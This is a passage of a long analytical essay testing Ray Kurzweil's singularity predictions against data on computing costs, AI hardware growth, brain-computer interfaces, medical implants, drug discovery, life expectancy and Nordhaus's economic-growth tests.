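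They have relied on these methods partly because transistors have stopped getting much cheaper. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures in 2023 showing that the cost per transistor had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Some analysts dispute this, but public estimates for newer chips are consistent with his figures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2020 that a finished 7-nanometre wafer, the silicon disc from which factories cut chips, cost about $9,300. Press reports in 2025 put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer from TSMC at about $30,000. The newer wafer cost about 3.2 times as much and had about 3.4 times the transistor density, so each transistor was only about 6 percent cheaper, without adjusting for inflation.

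Memory has recently become much more expensive. A 32-gigabyte set for a desktop computer cost about $100 in the summer of 2025 and more than $300 by the end of the year, because manufacturers had switched production to more profitable memory for AI systems. At more than $9 a gigabyte, memory cost roughly what it had at the start of the 2010s. In January 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected prices for large buyers to rise another 55 to 60 percent in one quarter.

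Earlier rises in memory prices ended, and this shortage may too. But the shortage, in which buyers with almost unlimited budgets compete for the same factories, supports a point Tuomi made more than twenty years ago. He argued that chips had developed under unusual economic conditions, in which the industry supplied new capacity regardless of what users needed, and that trends from those years would become a poor guide as chips grew more important to the economy.

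### How fast one chip is

For most of the twentieth century, computation became cheaper in large part because processors became faster. The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson found that the speed of a single processor on standard programs rose by about 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, doubling every 20 months. From 2015 to 2018 it rose by 3.5 percent a year, a rate that would take 20 years to double it. Growth has recovered somewhat since. On a common test of a single core, one of the several processors on a modern chip, Apple's M5 of 2025 scored about 1.8 times as high as its M1 of 2020, a gain of about 13 percent a year.

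Clock rates have risen slowly since 2004, mainly because the end of Dennard scaling made heat a limit. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor that year, and its fastest in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz for short bursts.

Engineers have therefore put more cores on each chip. This suits AI, which mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, because thousands of small circuits can each work on part of a table. Epoch AI estimates that the speed of leading AI chips has risen by about 36 percent a year. Extra cores help much less when each step depends on the result of the previous one. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, even a thousand cores will make it less than ten times faster.

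Electricity also limits computing capacity. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that the number of calculations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since 1946, a trend known as Koomey's law. He and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, later found that after 2000 the doubling took 2.7 years at full load. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. In 2023 Anson Ho and two colleagues estimated that the present kind of chip could become about 200 times as efficient before reaching physical limits. That allows fewer than eight doublings, which would take about sixteen years at the 2.1-year rate.

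### How much computation the world buys

The largest computers are a poor guide to the price of computation. Nordhaus found that IBM's standard supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of computing speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. The supercomputer's buyers were willing to pay more to have a great deal of computation in one place.

The same is true of AI companies. In a 2025 study with Epoch AI, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues examined more than 500 AI clusters, large groups of chips that work together. The speed of the leading cluster grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The table lists this growth rate with the other quantities.

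| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one core, Apple M1 to M5 | 13% | 5.8 years |
| AI computation per dollar | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Speed of one AI chip | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Speed of the largest AI cluster, 2019–2025 | 150% | 9 months |
| All the world's AI chips together, since 2022 | 230% | 7 months |

The last row is an estimate that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Chips are improving at about a quarter of the rate in that row, so it is not a measure of progress in technology.

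Measured in doublings, about 70 percent of the growth in the leading clusters' speed came from higher spending. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of the leading cluster's hardware rose 1.9-fold a year. Speed rose 2.5-fold a year, so speed per dollar rose about 1.3-fold, in line with Epoch AI's 30 percent. Over six years, speed rose about 240-fold, with spending contributing a factor of 47 and better value a factor of 5.

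If the leading company had spent the same amount every year, its clusters would have doubled in speed every 2.6 years. Rising investment, the second cause of acceleration in Kurzweil's model, has recently been much stronger than the first. Investment can't keep growing at this rate for long. The largest cluster in the study, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. Companies have built larger ones since. If the cost of the leading cluster kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would reach about $170 billion in 2030 and more than $4 trillion in 2035, roughly a seventh of US economic output in 2025.

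Growth could still continue if revenue from AI covered its cost, or if AI systems helped engineers design much cheaper chips, but the curve does not imply that either will happen.

### Matching the brain

To predict the date of human-level AI from the price of computation, forecasters needed to know how much computation it would take, and the brain was the only working example. The number of operations the brain does per second must be enough for human intelligence. Like Kurzweil, Moravec projected the hardware trend to that level and argued that its pace would make humanlike robots possible before the middle of the twenty-first century.

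Estimates of how many calculations per second it takes to match a human brain vary enormously. Kurzweil's is 2 × 10¹⁶. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* objected that Kurzweil assumes 200 calculations a second for each connection when fewer than 10 would be more realistic, which would lower the total at least tenfold. Moravec extrapolated from the retina, whose function engineers could roughly imitate, to about 10¹⁴. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. Copying an actual brain could take far more. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it would take 10¹⁸ to simulate individual brain cells and 10⁴³ to simulate individual molecules.

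Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, his estimate for the brain, around 2023. The RTX 4090, at 413 trillion per $1,000, fell short by a factor of 48, or about 28 if he meant 2001 dollars. His prediction that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010 was closer. China's Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013, using higher-precision arithmetic than his estimate required. By Moravec's lower estimate, a home gaming computer could have matched the brain's computing capacity in 2022.

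At today's pace of one doubling every 2.6 years, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move Kurzweil's date by 26 years, rather than the ten he gave.

Counting operations leaves out memory. Kurzweil's figures give the brain 10¹⁴ connections. A computer that stored each one in a single byte would need 100,000 gigabytes. That much memory would have cost about $300,000 at mid-2025 prices and $900,000 by the end of that year. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. A computer would also have to fetch 2 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second from memory to use every connection 200 times a second. The card can fetch about 10¹², which makes it 20,000 times too slow, a far bigger shortfall than in arithmetic. Brains avoid this problem because each connection both stores and processes information.

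The estimate also covers only running a mind that has already learned. Engineers built today's leading AI systems, which match experts on many tests, mostly by training them on enormous amounts of text instead of copying the brain as Kurzweil expected. This training took much more computation than running the systems does. A brain working at Kurzweil's rate for twenty years would do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train its model GPT-4 in 2022. The similarity may be a coincidence, since a person and a language model learn very different things in very different ways.

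OpenAI could do that much computation in 2022 because it had the money to run many thousands of chips for months. That year, $1,000 bought 413 trillion calculations a second. At that speed, the training would have taken about 1,500 years.

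## Prosthetics, implants and machines inside the body

Cheap computation may produce powerful AI, but Kurzweil's singularity also requires people to merge with it. The evidence that this has begun comes from medicine. Amputees control motorised hands with their muscles. Cochlear implants let deaf people hear, pacemakers keep hearts beating steadily, and electrodes deep in the brain reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. People who expect a singularity see these devices as early stages of one trend, in which machines get smaller, move further into the body and eventually link the brain to a computer network.

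In 2001 Kurzweil predicted robots the size of blood cells by about 2030. People would inject or swallow billions of them, and the robots would spread throughout the brain, whereas a surgeon can put an implant in only a few places. The robots would expand human memory a trillionfold and leave the body on command. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that brains will be linked to a network in the 2030s. He also expects simple brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a machine with brain activity or receive signals from it, to affect daily life within a decade much as smartphones do now.

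Today's devices are meant to restore part of an ability that someone has lost, but Kurzweil expects future ones to enhance people. Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, quotes him as saying that people with connected brains will be funnier, sexier and better at expressing love. Healthy people would have little reason to want an implant until it outperformed the body, so it matters how close current devices are to doing that.

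We can't answer this question by counting users. According to *Hand Transplants, Daily Functioning, and the Human Capacity for Limb Regeneration*, the number of people worldwide living with the loss of all or part of one arm rose from 1.16 million in 1990 to 2.1 million in 2019. Demand for artificial arms could therefore have grown by about 80 percent even if the arms hadn't improved.

### Artificial hands

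A myoelectric hand responds to the electrical signals that muscles produce when they contract. *Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Many people who have lost a hand still have the forearm muscles that bent and straightened the wrist, and electrodes in the prosthesis socket rest on the skin over them. When the wearer tenses the muscles that bent the wrist, a small processor amplifies the signal and a motor closes all the fingers together. Tensing the opposite muscles opens the fingers. In many models, a stronger contraction produces a faster and firmer grip.

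An institute in Moscow began commercial production of prosthetic hands controlled by muscle signals in 1957. Newer ones have a separate motor for each finger and can pinch, point or hold a key. But the wearer usually still controls the hand with only two muscle signals, and has to switch between grips by, for example, tensing both muscles at once. Sweat, fatigue, a slipping electrode or a different arm position can change the signals. Most hands also provide no sense of touch, so wearers have to watch what they are doing.

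Fricano and colleagues report that people with multi-grip hands did no better on two standard tests of hand function than people with single-grip hands. But after six months or more, the multi-grip users were more satisfied and found daily activities easier. The tests may miss some of what users value, but they should have detected a large improvement in dexterity.

The main alternative, a body-powered prosthesis, has no motor. The wearer moves a shoulder to pull a cable that runs from a harness to a hook or hand. The tension in the cable lets the wearer feel how hard the device is gripping. In 2016, Robert Radocy used one to beat people wearing motorised hands in the arm race at the first Cybathlon, a competition in Switzerland in which disabled people perform everyday tasks with assistive devices. He had used body-powered prostheses for decades and founded a company that makes them, so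 his win may owe as much to practice as to the equipment.

Many people give up their artificial arms, whether body-powered or electric. In a 2007 review of 25 years of surveys, Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau found that on average 26 percent of adults rejected body-powered arms and 23 percent rejected electric ones. Among children, the figures were 45 and 35 percent. *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation* cites higher rates of 50 percent for body-powered hooks and 39 percent for myoelectric hands. *Case-study of a user-driven prosthetic arm design* points out that people who abandon their prostheses tend to lose contact with the clinics that run the surveys, so even these rates may be too low.

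A later Austrian survey, *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees* (2020), tested whether newer technology had reduced prosthesis rejection. Researchers sent questionnaires to 68 people who had lost a hand or arm through injury. According to *Beyond the Device*, a 2026 editorial by the rehabilitation doctor Toda, 44 percent had rejected their prostheses, and the rate did not differ significantly between those who had their amputation before 2006 and those who had it afterwards.

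This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it appears. Even if all 68 people had replied and been split evenly between the two periods, the survey could easily have missed a 20-percentage-point fall in rejection. *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm* mentions some evidence that fewer US veterans abandon their prostheses than in the past, although 22 percent of those who lost one arm in recent combat had completely stopped using a prosthesis.

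Toda thinks early fitting and good training now matter more than the device. A person who struggles with a new prosthesis soon finds it quicker to use the remaining hand, and each success with that hand makes the prosthesis less appealing. The few Austrians who had received no training had all stopped using theirs. Toda's explanation is plausible, but it also shows how far these machines are from replacing the body, since for many tasks a healthy hand works better alone than with a motorised one.

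### Cochlear implants and pacemakers

The cochlear implant is probably the most successful device that connects to the nervous system. A processor behind the ear divides sound into frequency bands and sends each to an electrode in the inner ear, and the electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve. According to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, surgeons had implanted more than a million by 2022.

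The implants' performance has not kept pace with this growth. The implant that American regulators approved for adults in 1985 had 22 electrodes, and its maker's latest models also have 22. Adding more helps little because electric current spreads through the fluid of the inner ear, so neighbouring electrodes stimulate many of the same nerve fibres. In 2017 the hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng concluded that the implants' performance had remained largely unchanged while the number of research papers tripled every decade. The price of an implant had not fallen as expected either, even though the computing inside it got cheaper. Kurzweil's law, which predicts that information technologies get exponentially cheaper, therefore did not hold for the device as a whole.

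Pacemakers fit the trend towards smaller machines much better. The first fully implanted one, fitted by a Stockholm surgeon in 1958, had a volume of about 38 cubic centimetres. In 2013 doctors began implanting Medtronic's Micra, which is 0.8 cubic centimetres and sits inside the heart. Volume therefore fell 47-fold in 55 years, halving about every decade. If pacemakers had shrunk at the rate Kurzweil gave in 2001, about 5.6-fold in each dimension per decade, the 2013 model would have had about a fifth the volume of a red blood cell.

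In April 2025, engineers at Northwestern University described a pacemaker smaller than a grain of rice, 3.5 millimetres long and 1.8 wide, that fits in the tip of a syringe. A chemical reaction between its metal electrodes and body fluids powers it. A chest patch detects an irregular heartbeat and flashes infrared light through the skin to trigger each pulse. The device is meant for people who need pacing for only a few days, such as babies recovering from heart surgery, and it dissolves afterwards. The team tested it in animals and in donated human hearts.

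The engineers achieved this size partly by moving the sensing and control into the patch. Other useful medical machines also stay outside the body. In a recent talk, Kurzweil described the external artificial pancreas he uses for his diabetes, which measures his glucose. Doctors have little reason to implant a machine that does its job from outside, so medical need doesn't always push devices further into the body.

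### Microscopic robots

The closest thing to Kurzweil's robots so far is a machine that came from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan in December 2025. It is about 0.3 millimetres long, 0.2 wide and 0.05 thick, and carries a processor, temperature sensors and solar cells. It swims by creating an electric field that moves the surrounding liquid, and it signals the temperature through a pattern of movements that researchers read under a microscope.

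The robot has the volume of about 33,000 red blood cells and is several times too wide for a capillary. At Kurzweil's 2001 rate of shrinkage, it would shrink to the size of a blood cell in about 20 years, around 2046. It runs on light, which barely penetrates the skull, and the published experiments took place in liquid in a laboratory.

Other tiny machines are nearer to medical use because they have no onboard computer. In November 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that they had steered small gelatin capsules with magnets through the blood vessels of pigs and the brain fluid of a sheep. The capsules contain iron oxide, which makes them steerable, and can release a drug, such as one that dissolves clots. Doctors may well use something similar within a few years. But the magnets and controls remain outside the patient, and the capsules cannot exchange signals with neurons.

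Kurzweil's 2030 forecast would require a machine tens of thousands of times smaller than the Pennsylvania robot, containing a computer, a power supply, a radio and a way of communicating with neurons. Someone would have about four years to build it and show that billions of these machines are safe.

### Speech from brain signals

Brain-computer interfaces have made faster progress, although very few people have one. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people who had taken part in trials of implanted interfaces by the end of 2023. Elon Musk's Neuralink reported 21 participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. If Kurzweil means that as many people will use interfaces in 2034 as use smartphones now, about four billion, the number of users would have to double every five months from 2023. Headbands that need no surgery could spread that fast, but they pick up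 much weaker and blurrier signals through the skull.

The best results are in speech. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls the mouth and throat of someone who can no longer speak clearly. As the person tries to say sentences shown on a screen, a program learns which patterns of brain activity go with which speech sounds. It then estimates the sounds in new sentences, and a language model picks the most likely words.

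In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, decoded brain signals into text at 15 words a minute, with a vocabulary of 50 words. Two years later, a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000, although about one word in four was wrong. A man with motor neurone disease has since used an interface from the University of California, Davis, for thousands of hours at home. In 2025 the Davis team reported that he communicated at about 56 words a minute, with far fewer errors. The team also turned his brain signals directly into a synthetic voice with almost no delay. Listeners who heard only the voice could identify a little over half the words.

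People with paralysed hands can also type by trying to move their fingers as if on a keyboard. In a study that Justin Jude and colleagues released in 2025, one participant reached 22 words a minute with an error rate under 2 percent.

These results can transform the life of someone who cannot speak, but few healthy people would have brain surgery to get them. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, and a 2019 study of 37,000 volunteers found that people typed on their phones at 36. The interfaces decode movements that the user is trying to make, so they give people another way to express what they already want to say. Kurzweil's robots would have to send thoughts into the brain and make it cleverer, and no trial has attempted anything comparable.

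Still, decoding speed rose from 15 to 62 words a minute in two years, even though both teams decoded signals from 128 electrodes. The Stanford team placed its electrodes in the brain tissue, while the earlier team placed them on the surface, and better software also helped. AI can therefore improve a medical device considerably without exponential improvement in the hardware.

### How long until a whole brain

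A full merger would probably require contact with far more neurons. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. In 2022 Anne Urai and colleagues updated the analysis and put the doubling time at roughly 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for optical methods, in which neurons light up under a microscope when active.

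The table extends each trend to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The starting points are round figures for the leading experiments of the time.

| Method | Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 2011 estimate | 100 neurons in 2010 | 7.4 years | 30 | About 2230 |
| Electrodes, 2022 estimate | 2,500 neurons in 2019 | 5.2 years | 25 | About 2150 |
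| Optical methods | 1 million neurons in 2021 | 1.6 years | 16 | About 2047 |

The last row, which is very close to Kurzweil's 2045, is the least useful for people. Scientists can optically record a million neurons in mice that are genetically altered so that their neurons glow, using a window that replaces part of the skull. Light scatters in brain tissue, so the microscope can image only about the top millimetre. A human brain is more than ten centimetres across, so most of the remaining sixteen doublings would have to come from neurons that the method can't reach.

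Kurzweil could reply that an interface doesn't need to record every neuron. The speech results support him, since a few hundred electrodes were enough to recover sentences. He also mainly wants to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 16 billion neurons. Recording only those would take just two or three fewer doublings, saving about 18 years at the 2011 rate. A useful interface may need far fewer neurons, but nobody knows how many it would take to expand a person's intelligence, so extending the trend cannot show when the merger would happen.

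### Trials, surgery and abandoned implants

A surgeon has to reopen the skull to replace a faulty brain implant, while a chip maker can test a new design in days and fix flaws with software after selling a million processors. In Neuralink's first patient, in 2024, about 85 percent of the implant's fine threads slipped out of place within weeks. Engineers recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software, without repositioning the threads.

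Evidence of safety also accumulates slowly, partly because researchers can't learn in two years whether an implant will last for ten, however much computing power they have. BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, implanted its first interface in 2004. By 2021 it had 14 participants, who had lived with the devices for about 33 years in total. None had an infection inside the skull or suffered permanent harm from the implant. This is encouraging, but with so few patients, a complication that affected one person in twenty could easily have gone unseen. Infections after other kinds of brain-implant surgery occur at roughly that rate.

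Patients also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold a retinal implant called Argus II that gave blind people a crude form of vision through 60 electrodes. American regulators approved it in 2013, and more than 350 people received one. The company stopped making the device in 2019, nearly went bankrupt in 2020 and laid off most of its staff. In 2022 journalists at IEEE Spectrum found users who could no longer get repairs or replacement parts. Unlike an unsupported phone, an implant can only be removed with another operation.

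Better retinal implants followed. In an October 2025 study of a wireless chip two millimetres square, 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters on an eye chart. The chip's original developer had also run out of money, and another company bought the technology in 2024. The market for such devices is small and trials are expensive, so even a well-engineered product may not survive.

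### Eroom's law

Drug research provides the longest record of how medicine responds to better tools. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of roughly 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

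Researchers' tools improved greatly over the same period. Chemists could make hundreds of times as many compounds a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Kurzweil relied on such figures. In his 2006 Scientific American essay *Reprogramming Biology*, he argued that biology had become an information technology, whose capability would rise a thousandfold in less than a decade and a billionfold in 25 years. He was right about the price of sequencing a human genome, which had fallen 99.997 percent, or about 33,000-fold, by the time of his 2024 book. But drug discovery did not speed up nearly as much.

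Scannell and colleagues suggested several reasons. A new drug has to improve on all the good existing ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators become more cautious after each disaster. Companies spent freely when sales were high. They may also have relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target, which is easy to automate but often fails to predict what will work in a patient. This last reason especially weakens Kurzweil's argument, because making one step thousands of times faster helps little if that step wasn't the bottleneck.

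The long decline seems to have ended. In 2020 Scannell and other researchers reported that output per dollar had stopped falling around 2010 and had risen slightly since. They attributed much of this to better knowledge of disease genetics. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. But research spending has also grown considerably, and about half the recent approvals are for rare diseases, where trials can be small. The record since 2010 looks more like a recovery from a very low level than the start of exponential growth.

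### What AI could speed up

AI might change this record by finding better drugs, which could make trials faster. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He accepted that trials take time but thought many are slow because the drugs barely work.

The statistics of trials support his argument. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial, for example, needed only 170 infections to show 95 percent protection, and regulators authorised the vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments had also removed the financial risk, and infections were common enough to give a result within months. Developers of a treatment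 meant to prevent dementia twenty years later still bear the financial risk and have to wait much longer for a result.

AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts protein shapes that once took researchers months or years to work out, and its database covers about 200 million proteins. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug for it. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Larger trials will have to confirm this result.

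In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of drugs discovered with AI had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the usual rate. Only ten had reached the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and about 40 percent of those passed, roughly the same as other drugs. So AI may be better at designing safe molecules than at identifying which biological process to change.

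Even if AI made laboratory work much faster, trials would still limit how quickly a drug could be developed. Suppose a drug takes five years of laboratory work and seven years of trials. If AI cut the laboratory work to six months, the total would fall from twelve years to seven and a half. Companies could test many more drugs in parallel, which might matter more than speed, but each drug's trials would still require patients, doctors and time.

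### Life expectancy

Kurzweil expects medical progress to reach what he calls "longevity escape velocity", the point at which research adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Several of his dates for longer lives have passed. In his 1999 book, he forecast that the expected human life span would exceed 100 years by 2019, according to Coast to Coast AM's *human life expectancy*. In the United States, it was 78.8 years in 2019. In the 2006 essay, he expected the annual gain to exceed a year within 15 years, or by 2021. In 2009, he claimed that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

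He later predicted escape velocity for 2029, for between 2029 and 2035 for people who look after their health, and for around 2032. In 2006 he said it was 15 years away, and in 2024 he said five to eleven, so he has postponed the date by fewer years than have passed.

Measured gains in life expectancy are far below the full year per year that Kurzweil needs. In a passage quoted by NAB Amplify, he says scientific progress adds six or seven weeks a year to the life expectancy of the average American or Briton, about an eighth of what he needs. American life expectancy rose from about 77.7 years in 2006 to 79.0 in 2024, or less than four weeks a year. Overdoses and the pandemic reduced this gain, so it understates what medicine achieved. But in 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains had generally slowed since 1990 across the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the countries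 where people live longest.

The past is also a poor guide because most of the increase in life expectancy since 1800 came from preventing early deaths. If a fifth of babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 70, life expectancy is 56. Saving all the babies raises it to 70 without anyone living past 70, and this can only happen once. In *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, a Freethink extract from his 2024 book, Kurzweil agrees that most of the easy gains against infectious disease are over and that the remaining problems arise within the body.

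Demographers estimate that curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because people who avoid one disease of old age soon face another. For life expectancy to rise by a year every year, medicine would have to do the equivalent of curing cancer every three years, or slow the ageing that makes all these diseases more common. Several drugs extend the lives of mice by 10 to 25 percent, and companies are testing treatments that might do something similar in people. But none has yet lengthened human life in a trial, and a trial long enough to show this would take decades.

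## Whether the economy and research show the acceleration

Better tools sped up drug discovery much less than Kurzweil expected, but medicine could be an exception. If cheap computation and the other indicators represent technology as a whole, broader measures should be accelerating too. Productivity is the obvious one to check because better ways of making things let the same work and equipment produce more, whether in a chip factory or a bakery.

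In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reports that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Computation became trillions of times cheaper over the same period.

### Why substitution decides the result

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus, the economist who reconstructed the history of computing costs, tried to work out when cheap computation would make the whole economy accelerate. He first circulated the paper in 2015 and revised it in 2017.

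He starts by arguing that the economy doesn't run on information alone. An iPhone can't produce food, and factories need labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheap computation therefore depends on how easily people can use it in place of other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. When an input gets cheaper, its share of total cost rises if the elasticity is above 1, because buyers switch to it so readily, and falls if the elasticity is below 1.

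Nordhaus's model has two equations:

Y = F(AK, L) and dK/dt = sY − δK

Y is output, K is information capital such as computers and software, and L is everything else, which he calls labour. A is the productivity of information capital and grows at a constant rate h. People invest a fraction s of output, and capital wears out at rate δ.

The table shows what happens to output if effective information capital, AK, grows enormously while labour stays fixed. It assumes that the elasticity is constant and that capital earns 30 percent of income at the start.

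| Elasticity of substitution | Output after AK rises 1,000-fold | Output after AK rises a millionfold | Capital's final share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 8 times | 63 times | 30% |
| 1.25 | 24 times | 4,800 times | 87% |
| 2 | 104 times | 90,000 times | 99.8% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise by more than about 43 percent, however good computers become, because labour is the bottleneck. With an elasticity above 1, capital gradually takes over production. Output then becomes proportional to AK, and its growth rate approaches

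h + s(Y/K) − δ

Since Y/K grows at the rate h, the growth rate keeps rising. In Nordhaus's example, labour is constant, A rises by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. The growth rate exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, although workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

Output in this model grows doubly exponentially in the long run, so it is finite at every date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model with a true mathematical singularity, in which production generates data and data raises productivity. In a simplified version, productivity A equals output Y to the power ω, with ω between 0 and 1, and labour no longer matters. Before wear and tear, dK/dt is then proportional to capital K raised to the power 1/(1 − ω), which is greater than 1, so growth is hyperbolic. A fairly small change in what drives A therefore determines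 whether output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Nordhaus also examined whether consumers might slow economic growth by spending a smaller share of their budgets on goods that get cheaper. Using data on up to 90 categories of American spending since 1929, he found that goods with falling relative prices tended to lose a little of their share, which lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods as a group gained share, but even if that continued, total growth would only approach the growth rate of the information sector.

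### Nordhaus's six tests

If the economy were approaching this kind of singularity, several measurable quantities should move in particular directions. The results below are from Nordhaus's 2017 revision, which uses American data.

| Measure | Sign predicted | Sign found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, then slowed to 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
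| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Productivity growth outside information industries | Rising | No broad rise | Negative |

The last test checks whether statisticians have missed large improvements in information technology. If they had, the industries that use it would seem to be getting more productive for no visible reason.

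Nordhaus counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes that level when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. At the recent pace, this would happen in 2100, give or take 20 years. By the same method, information capital would need more than a century to become dominant.

Figures in Nordhaus's 2015 draft make the second positive result look even weaker. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, made up 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960, 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012, so most of the rise came before the web. The share made up by computers fell between 1990 and 2012 because their prices dropped faster than purchases grew.

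Two of the draft's tests, on the prices of capital goods and the growth of wages, were negative, and the revision replaced them with those in the first and last rows of the table. The published paper kept the revised six, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a project that follows them with newer data. In the published introduction, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near and hopes the tests can give early warning.

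At least one of the positive indicators, capital's share of income, has continued to rise. In the third quarter of 2025, American workers outside farming received about 54 percent of the income their businesses generated, the lowest share since records began in 1947. At Nordhaus's rate, capital's share would take more than 70 years to rise from the remaining 46 percent to 80 percent. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as higher rents or weaker competition. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cautions that positive readings would be consistent with explosive growth from AI but wouldn't prove that it was coming.

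The negative results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2014. The estimate of a century is much less reliable, because Nordhaus got it by extending two slow trends in a straight line. His own model has growth speeding up, and a straight line would miss a break in those trends. Participants in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, complained that he used a short run of data and a model with strong assumptions, though one of them still thought the tests made a singularity before 2100 less likely than not. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, asks for a simple alternative model that fits the data better. That seems a fair demand of people who think the economy is already accelerating.

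### Kurzweil's growth forecast and the value of free goods

Kurzweil made a testable forecast about the American economy in 2001, writing that it "wants" to grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation. He thought it could do so without causing inflation, that its underlying growth would be doubly exponential, and that recessions would probably be short and shallow. He left the paragraph containing the 3.5 percent figure out of later reprints.

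Economic growth averaged about 2.2 percent a year from 2002 to 2024. It exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic. Seven years after the forecast, the country entered its worst recession since the 1930s. If the economy had grown by 3.5 percent a year since 2001, output in 2024 would have been about a third, or roughly $10 trillion, higher.

Kurzweil acknowledges in his 2024 book that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He explains this by arguing that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital goods. MIT paid $3.1 million for the computer he used as a student, and all of that counted as economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to measured activity, and many of the services on it are free.

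He estimates the missing value from the time people spend on social media. In 2020, about 186 million American adults used social media, and users spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that time was worth $287 billion a year. For all social media, he gets more than $1 trillion.

Even if we accept the larger figure, it covers only a tenth of the $10 trillion. It also counts the whole value of the time as a gain, when many users would otherwise have been watching television or talking to friends. If an hour on Facebook is worth $7.25 to someone and an hour of television is worth $6, the hour on Facebook makes that person only $1.25 better off.

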